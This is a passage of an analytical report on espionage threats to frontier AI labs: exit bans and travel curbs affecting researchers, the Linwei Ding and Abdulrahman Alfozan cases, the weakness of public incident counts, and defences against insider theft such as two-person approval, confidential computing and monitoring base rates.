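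China lifted the ban in September, after negotiations with US officials. Reuters' *Chinese American Wells Fargo Banker Allowed to Leave China* (2025) gives the ban's length as five months, which seems inconsistent with Bloomberg's report in July that the banker had entered the country only in recent weeks.

In the same month that Mao's case became public, news emerged that the Ministry of State Security had kept a US Patent and Trademark Office employee in China since mid-April. He was on a private trip. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* said the reported reason was that he had not disclosed his government job on his visa application, and that he was believed to be the first US government employee under a Chinese exit ban. Trivium China's *China imposes exit bans on two US citizens* (2025) noted that he, like Mao, was a Chinese-born American citizen. The cases are consistent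 with the view that former Chinese citizens run a greater risk than other foreigners, though two cases cannot prove a pattern.

A person under an exit ban may still be free to live in a hotel and use a phone, but they cannot go home to their family or job. Officials can also call them in for questioning as often as they like. This gives a state a good deal of leverage without an arrest.

China can bar its own citizens from leaving on wider grounds. The 2012 law already allowed central government departments to stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests". Article 4 of Order 841 also lets the commerce ministry or another department bar citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on these bans, whereas bans for fraudulently obtained travel documents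 last from six months to three years.

Lawyers and trade specialists read Article 4 differently. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a briefing by a Japanese export-control body, treats it as a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no particular law has been broken. Song and Guan say a ban requires a violation, and that nobody can be barred from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. The wording of the technology clause supports Song and Guan, but authorities can still use the older, vaguer ground, so their reading protects people less than it might seem to.

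Some situations that Song and Guan tell companies to check are common in AI, such as an employee leaving to join a foreign competitor. They also ask whether remote access, or even a conversation, could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. If so, an engineer who moved from a Chinese developer to an American lab might face an exit ban when he visits home, because of knowledge he took with him years earlier. This is only a possibility so far, and TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about export control, had found no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November.

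Order 841 entitles people to written notice of a ban, with the reasons and the means of appeal, but officials can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A traveller may therefore learn of a ban only at passport control. Before leaving, travellers can check for unsettled lawsuits or debts in China, and take legal advice if they once worked there on controlled technology. If the checks or the advice raise concerns, the safest choice is not to go.

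### After the return

A device that has been out of its owner's sight may carry malware, so the lab should examine or wipe it before it connects to anything important. Passwords used on the trip should also be changed.

The lab also needs to know whom the employee met and what those people wanted. In the GE case, one conversation in the week after the trip would not have been enough, because Xu asked for design information in January, more than seven months after the lecture. He had invited the engineer back to Nanjing in the meantime. A lab therefore has to ask staff to report later messages from people they met abroad, including friendly ones.

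The GE engineer had shown details he later regretted sharing. A researcher who does the same will hesitate to admit it if they expect to lose their job, so the lab will find out much later or never. A debriefing works best when the employer treats an honest mistake as information about the other side's methods.

### China's limits on its own researchers

In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised in Business Recorder. Officials feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, and that the United States would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards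 whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris.

By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, said certain founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. China had long required this of nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but rarely of people at private firms.

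In September, China extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who must now get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. China's industry ministry did not respond to questions about either report. An executive whose family stays behind has a strong reason to return, although according to the reports, the aim is to prevent technology leaks.

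These approvals seem to be separate from Order 841. The published regulation applies only after a violation, while the reported system selects people who have done nothing wrong and takes effect before they book a flight. Anyone who reads only the regulation would underestimate how closely China controls its AI researchers' travel.

Chinese authorities trying to keep an AI company's technology and staff may bar its founders from leaving the country, even if the company has moved its headquarters abroad. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and the US company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. While Chinese authorities investigated the deal, they barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Straits Times. CISTEC dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March 2026, six months before Order 841 came into force, so officials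 must have relied on older powers. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Chinese scientists also have reason to worry about the US border. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said in June 2026 that many people he was dealing with were under investigation, and that some had been stopped at the border or had their homes searched. He compared the trend to an earlier Justice Department programme and said most of the investigations had not led to charges. He gave no totals, and a lawyer hears mainly from people in trouble, so we can't tell from his account how common border stops are. A researcher who hears it may still decide not to attend a conference in California.

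### No public case from a frontier lab

There is no publicly known case of officials coercing a named frontier-lab employee during travel. The fear that it could happen is inferred from other industries and from the laws described above. Each documented case shows only part of what is feared. Xu wanted valuable technology, but he used flattery and money and did not threaten his guest. Officials did restrict Mao and the patent office employee, but there are no reports that they demanded technical secrets.

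The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nothing has happened, since coercion tends to stay hidden and even an employee who refused might keep quiet to protect relatives. But many people have left AI labs and spoken freely about them. If officials routinely pressured lab staff for information during family visits, one of those former employees would probably have described it by now.

Public warnings about spies in the labs, even if accurate, do not show whether officials threaten employees who travel abroad. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" China already had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offered no evidence, as UDN noted, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

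### Travel controls and what they cost

The cheapest control is a clean device, a laptop or phone that holds only what the trip requires and has no saved passwords or access to the lab's systems. It protects the lab's information if the device is searched at a border, copied in a hotel room or stolen. The lab has to buy some equipment, and the researcher gets less done that week. A researcher with urgent work may be tempted to log in from a personal phone, so the lab also has to block that access.

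Requiring approval before travel lets the lab check the invitation, the fee and the slides, and means that somebody will notice if the employee does not come back on time. It also takes up staff time and intrudes on private life, since an employee may have to tell their employer about a parent's illness before flying home. OpenAI has advised its staff to take far less intrusive precautions, such as hiding the company logo and using a privacy screen, which help on a train but do not protect against an exit ban.

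Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication among the measures for ISL4 and ISL5, the levels at which a lab tries to protect its ideas from state operations. They expect measures at those levels to change how a lab works and think some would need government help. They do not recommend that every lab adopt them. Banning travel to certain countries would remove most of the dangers at the border and the hotel, but researchers' relatives abroad would remain exposed.

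Such a ban would most harm people with family in the country concerned, who would miss weddings and funerals. Meeting relatives in a third country could help, unless those relatives also need permission to travel. Some researchers would leave the lab rather than comply, and a few might go home for good, taking what they know with them. Bloomberg made a similar point about China's curbs, which may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. A rule based on what each person can access, with exceptions for family emergencies, would restrict fewer people than one that covers all staff.

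Conferences would also suffer, since researchers go to them to hear about failed experiments and unfinished work that never reach a paper. People can also remain cautious after a rule is lifted. The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026) reports that worries about future security clearances are discouraging some young Americans from studying in China, which will leave fewer people able to judge what Chinese labs are doing.

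Restrictions on travel and contact could also end conversations about the risks of AI. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. A lab can host such a meeting fairly safely, in a room away from its research teams and with an agreed agenda. The meeting is harder to arrange if the visitors cannot get permission to leave their country or fear questioning when they land.

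## What prosecutions and official counts show

US prosecutors have charged at least two people who worked inside frontier AI labs in the United States. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026, and the judge later threw out half of the verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. In both cases, the evidence of a foreign government's involvement has turned out weaker than officials first suggested. Nobody has made public a case in which a government coerced a frontier-lab employee abroad.

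### Ding's access and his other companies

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, his work gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors dated his first upload to 21 May 2022, about three years after Google hired him, so a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing.

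Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names the company as Rongshu and adds that he visited it late that year and began joining investor meetings around December. In 2023 he founded his own AI company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company.

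Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), an early report, dated the start of the copying to 2021, shortly after the job offer. Later evidence puts the first upload in 2022, some months before the offer. Even if Ding had declared the offer promptly, a review of his file transfers starting that day would have been too late to prevent the first ones.

The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes how he pitched his start-up at an investment firm's demo day in Beijing in November 2023, while he still worked at Google. A Zhisuan document he circulated that month mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

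### What he took

The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's custom AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them. This was infrastructure design, and nobody accused the defendant of taking model weights.

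Other figures for the theft exist because people have counted different things. The FBI found more than 500 unique files in his personal accounts, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024), and a second indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives a total of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. If that is right, more than 99 per cent of the pages contained no trade secrets, so the number of files is a poor guide to the damage.

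### Nineteen months

According to the indictment, Ding's uploads continued for 49 weeks, until 2 May 2023. Over that period, 500 files would average about ten a week, and 1,000 files about 20. He may have copied them in bursts, but that average would be hard to distinguish from an engineer's normal work.

In December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload and less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. Prosecutors said he hid his activities from Google, for instance by having an intern use his badge while he was in China so that he seemed to be at the office.

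Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which does not explain what alerted the company. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, about two months after his pitch in Beijing. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that his public appearance as the head of a start-up drew attention to him before the theft of the files did.

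Several of Google's controls failed. The company allowed Ding to make a long series of uploads to a personal account, its badge records showed him in the wrong place, and it relied on him to declare his outside work. Records were more useful as evidence than for detecting what he was doing. The files were in an account in his name, so he could hardly deny having them once the FBI had a warrant.

Google may also have given too many people access to the documents. Ding's defence argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury still convicted him, but US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a lab that shares documents too freely can weaken its case in court as well as its security.

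### Why the espionage convictions fell

US law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. Both require a theft, but for economic espionage prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected to one. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

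A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained an expanded indictment with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. They coordinated it through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint body of the Justice and Commerce Departments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025). After 11 days of evidence and argument, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

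Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that he could not have committed economic espionage because no foreign government sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, Courthouse News reported, because the statute does not require a government to have taken part. The charge depended on what Ding knew or intended.

Prosecutors could not prove that. On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. He found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but the charged thefts had ended that April. Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme also came too late to show his intent when he copied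 the files.

In the ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of a plan to help a foreign state. Twelve days later, at sentencing, the same judge called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions may be compatible, since a person can copy files steadily for a year without a workable plan for using them.

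Ding's theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500.

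Such a low guideline range suggests that nobody proved a large financial loss. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury in closing that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The jury could convict without deciding whether that was true, because taking the documents with the required intent was enough. The case therefore establishes that an engineer stole valuable designs, but not that anyone in China built anything with them.

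### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices. Investigators believe it had been there for two days. The company used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and commercial partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with a US green card, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

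Prosecutors cite camera footage that shows Alfozan near the conference room in late September, although he had no permission to enter it, Daily Sabah reports. On 5 October he allegedly went in to collect the recorder, which OpenAI had already found. Investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about recording devices, with details that matched the recorder. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that his phone held pictures of another recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, which prosecutors regard as possible preparation for more recordings.

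No trial has tested any of this yet. Alfozan's lawyers have offered innocent explanations for some of it, telling the court that electronic devices found in his home monitor heat, water use and the family cat's litter box.

### The Saudi connection

Prosecutors used Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that he would flee if a judge released him. They said he had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages, as recently as 5 October, with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family about joining an AI project in the kingdom. In one message, he was told that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested (Mint, 2026).

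These messages could be part of an ordinary job search. Saudi Arabia is openly recruiting AI specialists, and an employee who is waiting for stock has a strong reason not to be fired. Prosecutors also said he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the state AI company. This is harder to assess, because the information would be useful to Saudi officials dealing with OpenAI but also to an engineer thinking of working for Humain.

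When the FBI arrested Alfozan, he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, by Metz and Mekelburg, reports that the Saudi consulate booked an earlier flight for his wife and child, and that a relative in the Saudi navy then replaced it with one that left on 10 October. The defence said his wife had to leave the United States by the 12th because her work authorisation had ended. Alfozan was about to start parental leave, had made 20 round trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, and expected to become a US citizen soon.

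The consulate offered to pay Alfozan's whole bond and promised not to issue him travel documents. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said the offer read like "a complete blank check", asked what Alfozan himself would be risking, and on 19 October refused to release him. A government may pay for a citizen's defence without having given him orders, so the offer is better evidence of a flight risk than of who, if anyone, wanted the recordings.

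By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of nothing to suggest Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

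Nick Parker, a prosecutor, told Tse that day that one of Alfozan's devices had yielded 540 recordings, and that dozens of them were of OpenAI meetings. He also said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because engineers handle trade secrets at work and possession alone is not theft. Whether the material was stolen depends largely on how it got there, which is not yet public. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove "illusory".

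The next day prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, gave him a reason to abandon the case. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported the request on 3 December, hours before the hearing. His trial is provisionally set to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence wants to postpone it.

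### What stopped the recorder

Within days of the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in a meeting room can capture research ideas and business plans without any such access.

If the allegations are true, the rule about who could enter the room failed, since a man without permission got in more than once. The cameras did not stop him either, though they later helped to identify him. The breach was discovered because somebody noticed an object that did not belong there. Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest, whereas Ding, whose uploads to a personal cloud account left colleagues no physical device to find, kept his job for 19 months after the first upload.

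The recorder spent only two days behind the television, but OpenAI's security may have been weaker than that suggests. Parker described dozens of recordings of company meetings, and the press accounts do not say when or where Alfozan allegedly made them. If some are older than the device in the conference room, OpenAI missed those recordings even though it caught the last one quickly.

### The official count

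Two prosecutions are too few to show how common insider theft is at AI labs. People who want a larger number often cite the roughly 2,900 incidents counted by the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies that handle government secrets.

The figure covers universities and cleared contractors, which are companies permitted to hold classified information, but it does not measure AI firms. Frontier labs may attract some of the same spies as defence contractors, but their secrets, staff and security rules differ. Their rate of incidents could be much higher or much lower, and the figure can't show which.

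An "incident" may be only a strange email or an unusually persistent question at a conference, because cleared contractors have a legal duty to report suspicious contacts. The 2,900 total is therefore not a count of successful thefts or of spies. It also depends on how willing people are to report. If the agency trained contractors better next year, it might record more incidents even if foreign services did not change their behavior.

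The count is good evidence that organisations with valuable technology receive many approaches and that some of their staff recognise them. A lab that has never recorded an approach should probably check whether its reporting system works before concluding that there were none.

### Google's estimate of honey traps

A member of Google's security team, who can see internal reports, says suspected honey traps at the company have nearly doubled in a year. This claim is closer to the subject because Google is the parent company of a frontier lab.

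But the public account gives neither the numbers nor the test for calling an approach suspicious. Without the starting number, readers can't judge how significant the doubling is. A rise from 4 cases to 8 might be chance, while a rise from 200 to 400 would almost certainly reflect a real change of some kind.

Even a large increase in reported cases might come from more reporting. Suppose that strangers with bad intentions approach 100 employees each year, and that 20 of those employees tell the security team. If a training course raises that number to 40, the team sees twice as many cases without any increase in approaches. Training also makes people suspicious of innocent strangers, which would raise the count further. AI companies have been giving their staff such warnings, so this explanation is at least as plausible as a doubling of foreign operations.

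### Jacob Coxon's 90 per cent

Coxon spent three years on pretraining research (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the *South China Morning Post*, he claimed in a podcast interview with the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David that both companies had Chinese spies, but gave no evidence. When Bet-David asked how sure he was, Coxon said 90 per cent. He would have seen how labs guard their research, but nothing suggests that he took part in counterintelligence investigations.

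Coxon's 90 per cent figure implies only a fairly small amount of spying. If each employee of a hypothetical 5,000-person lab has the same independent chance, *p*, of being a spy, the chance that the lab has at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5000. That equals 90 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 2,200, which means an average of 2.3 spies at the lab. Somebody who believed that 99.95 per cent of the staff were loyal would reach roughly Coxon's conclusion.

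Coxon made a much stronger claim about the consequences, saying that a larger American lead would bring little advantage because China could steal the advances at any time and catch up. One spy in a company of thousands does not give a state that ability, because the spy may work on billing or on a project that doesn't interest the Chinese government.

Paul Triolo called Coxon's statement irresponsible, and he had good reason to worry about its effects. Claiming that spies are almost certainly present without saying who they might be encourages colleagues to suspect anyone Chinese. Antena 3 began its report by stating that almost 40 per cent of the labs' employees are Chinese, which misreads a MacroPolo figure about top AI researchers across the United States. But Triolo did not show that Coxon is wrong. He offered no estimate of his own, and there is no public evidence from which to make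 a good one.

Alfozan's arrest, which became public soon after the interview, does not settle the argument. He is a Saudi citizen, and prosecutors have not accused him of working for China or any other government.

### Detection bias

The number of known cases depends on how many thefts occur and what share of them come to light, and both are unknown. If investigators discover half of all thefts, two known cases would suggest about four in total. If they discover one in a hundred, the same two cases would suggest about 200. Nobody has measured that share for AI labs. Brandon Pugh, then a cybersecurity specialist at the R Street Institute, told Axios in 2024 that such thefts were hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees", but a percentage can't be derived from his opinion.

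Thieves who are caught also differ from those who escape. Ding left copies in an account under his own name, promoted his company on a public stage and stayed where US police could arrest him. A person who memorised one training method and explained it to a friend would have left none of that evidence. Ding, whom the judge described as disorganised, still kept his job for 19 months, so we can probably learn very little about careful thieves from prosecutions.

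The public also sees only some of the cases that companies discover. An employer may dismiss someone quietly to avoid embarrassment or having to discuss its secrets in court, and prosecutors choose cases they expect to win. Companies that do not look for thefts will report none, and in 2024 John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller AI companies he had advised had not thought about the problem at all.

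Prosecutions are also slow. Ding's first upload came 44 months before the verdict, and Google may have changed its security several times in between. The number of convictions in 2026 therefore partly reflects how labs protected themselves in 2022.

Some of the cases missing from public totals are false alarms rather than uncounted spying, because an employee whom investigators clear may never appear in those totals. Convictions give a minimum for the number of thefts that courts have confirmed, but the number of suspicious approaches does not give a maximum, because it includes harmless contacts and leaves out everything that nobody noticed.

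None of the public estimates are measurements, but a lab could measure its own detection rate. It could ask trusted staff to copy 50 harmless marked files in different ways and count how many the security team caught. If the team caught ten, its detection rate for that kind of copying would be 20 per cent. The result would not apply to secrets shared in conversation, and the volunteers might be better or worse at hiding than a real thief.

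### Who benefits from a high or low number

Law enforcement agencies have a reason to present a theft as part of a national threat. In the Justice Department's release on the Ding verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". The espionage charge did not require prosecutors to prove that, and the judge later found that they had not proved even the lesser claim about his intent. The release also announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. That conviction no longer stands, but a list of espionage cases compiled from press releases is likely to include it.

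The same thing happened with Alfozan's case before any trial. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed the importance of winning the race to develop AI, although the complaint alleged only the interception of conversations. President Trump had already given Clayton a central role in AI oversight, so a case that made the race look more urgent also made his job look more important.

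Security companies profit from high estimates because they sell protection. Coxon has no product to sell, but he thinks the labs are moving too fast towards AI that can improve itself, and there is less point in racing ahead of China if it can steal any advance. He may sincerely believe that it can, but that belief also supports his argument.

The labs have reasons both to publicize espionage and to keep it quiet. Warnings about foreign spies can help them win government protection or support for restrictions on Chinese competitors, but a confirmed theft from a lab makes customers and investors doubt it. The labs also know the most, since they keep the records of internal investigations and dismissals. They could give an independent body separate yearly totals for confirmed thefts, suspicions and false alarms, to be published without naming any employee or company.

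## Security measures against people who already have access

A lab can't tell in advance which employees will steal, so most of its internal controls limit what any one person can take. These limits apply to everyone, so they also slow down the honest staff who do nearly all of the work.

### Least privilege and two-person approval

Under least privilege, a researcher who only needs to test a model's answers can send it prompts but can't copy its weights. The lab should withdraw permissions when the researcher changes projects. Labs can easily forget to do this, because people rarely complain about having too much access. Just-in-time access avoids the problem by granting a permission for a few hours and then removing it automatically.

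Least privilege works best against careless insiders, who can't expose files they have no access to, and against self-interested ones who browse other teams' work for something to sell. It offers little protection against employees whose jobs require sensitive access. For these employees, a lab can require two-person approval, in which a second authorised person must review and agree to a request to copy the weights or change the software that protects them.

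In Sella Nevo's example, a lab chief is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 trusted employees is loyal, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would betray the lab. The same assumptions can be used to estimate how much the two measures could help.

| People with full access to the weights | Chance of a theft if one person can act alone | Chance of a theft if two have to act together |
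|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that any two disloyal employees would find each other and approve each other's requests, so a lab that chose the approver at random would do better than the column shows. But the calculation also treats each employee's disloyalty as independent of the others'. A state that has recruited one employee can ask who usually approves the requests and try to recruit that person next.

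Two-person approval fails if the second person agrees without checking the request. Someone who receives 20 requests a day from colleagues they like will soon approve them out of habit, so a lab has to keep requests rare enough that the approver checks each one.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a file while it is in storage or moving across a network. To run a model, however, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and an administrator of that computer may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing performs the decryption inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's own operating system can't read. It works in four steps:

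1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. When a machine starts up, its processor produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded.
3. The key server compares the statement with a list of approved programs and releases the key only if they match.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends out only the model's answers.

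Allowing only approved programs to read the weights stops people who control the machine but have no reason to read them, such as system administrators and a cloud provider's technicians. It protects equally well against a planted technician and someone using an honest technician's stolen password. The lab still has to trust whoever can change the list of approved programs, because a malicious program on that list could send the weights out. Two-person approval is therefore most useful for changes to the list.

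The hardware used for confidential computing has flaws too. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a cheap device wired between a server's processor and memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD chips. An outsider would struggle to attach such a device, but a data-centre technician might manage it, so a lab that uses confidential computing still has to guard the server room.

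RAND (2024) recommended that labs prioritise measures including confidential computing, insider-threat programmes and reducing the number of people with access to the weights. It found that labs had not widely adopted any of these, although all were feasible within a year.

### Compartmentalisation

Confidential computing can hide weights from the people who run the machines, but researchers have to understand a training method to improve it. A lab can still keep most researchers from learning all of its methods through compartmentalisation, which divides the work into projects with separate lists of authorised people. For example, someone who studies how to clean training data doesn't learn the model's architecture.

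If 60 researchers share all their ideas, any one of them could give away everything. If the lab splits them into six compartments of ten, each researcher knows roughly a sixth of the secrets. But only 270 of the 1,770 possible pairs of researchers could still discuss their work with each other, a drop of 85 per cent. Many of the lost conversations would never have happened anyway, but a lab can't know beforehand which ones would have led to a discovery.

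Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartments as the main structural defence against planted insiders, because a lab is unlikely to detect a capable one. Compartments limit the damage even if the lab never discovers the spy. They work equally well against recruited or coerced insiders, but less well against executives, who need to see across compartments to run the company.

### Restricted rooms

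Protecting conversations and whiteboards requires physical barriers. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company also separates private meeting rooms from public ones and sets different access rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta's rule applies the principle of least privilege to physical access, since high rank alone doesn't give someone a reason to see the research.

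Closed rooms keep out visitors, cleaners and employees from other teams, including those who would plant a device or read a screen. They don't stop a member of the team that works inside. The lab also has to enforce its limits on who may enter, which OpenAI failed to do if the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are true.

### Behaviour monitoring

Monitoring software learns what each employee normally does and reports unusual behavior. It might send an alert if an engineer who usually opens 30 files a day opens 900, or starts reading files from a project they don't belong to. Data-loss-prevention software blocks or reports attempts to send documents labelled as sensitive to a personal account.

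Software that flags departures from a person's normal behaviour is best suited to catching insiders who change suddenly, such as an engineer who copies files in the week before leaving for a competitor. A patient thief can stay within the normal range, as Linwei Ding may have done at Google. Planted insiders may also be hard to detect, because if they have behaved suspiciously since their first day, the software may treat that behaviour as normal.

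Some of RAND's measures don't rely on past behaviour. In a "canary trap", a lab gives different people slightly different versions of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. RAND also includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties. An employee who hides something by doing a task personally every day then has to let somebody else do it for two weeks, and the replacement may notice.

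Records of what employees ask AI tools are a newer source of evidence. According to the FBI's complaint, Alfozan spent about a month asking an internal AI agent about meeting-room calendars and equipment. OpenAI says it used its own models to identify who had planted the recorder. The investigation began after somebody found the device. Employees have ordinary reasons to ask about meeting rooms, so a monitor might not have found the same questions suspicious before then.

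### Why most alerts are false

Like a checklist of warning signs, monitoring software tends to flag more loyal employees than disloyal ones, because theft is so rare. If five of a lab's 5,000 employees were disloyal, software that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag four disloyal employees and about 50 loyal ones. Only about 7 per cent of the people flagged would be disloyal.

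More generally, if *b* is the share of employees who are disloyal, *s* the share of disloyal employees the software catches and *f* the share of loyal employees it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged person is disloyal is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For half the alerts to be correct, the lab would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.08 per cent without catching fewer disloyal employees.

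In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the lie-detector tests that some government agencies give their staff, the US National Academies made a similar calculation for a hypothetical group of 10,000 people that included ten spies.

| Screening method | Disloyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged | Share of flagged people who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software, 5 disloyal in 5,000 | 4 | About 50 | About 7% |
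| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10 in 10,000 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms, 10 in 10,000 | 2 | 39 | About 5% |

The stricter setting clears nearly all the loyal employees, but it also clears eight of the ten spies. The review concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in employee screening. The monitoring software looks better only because the example assumes it makes few mistakes. Nobody has published such error rates for a frontier lab, and they would be hard to measure with so few known thieves.

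Monitoring is still useful despite the false alarms, because a security team that can't investigate 5,000 people can look quietly at 54. Checking whether each employee had a reason to open the files will clear up most false alarms. A second, independent check that catches 80 per cent of disloyal employees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal ones would narrow the 54 to about three disloyal employees and two or three loyal ones. However, a lab that runs its software every month gets new false alarms each time. If the errors were independent from month to month, about 570 loyal employees would come under suspicion at least once in a year.

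Most of those people never need to know that an alert flagged them. The harm comes when a manager treats an alert as an accusation, or when colleagues hear that security has been asking about someone.

### An employee under threat who wants to resist

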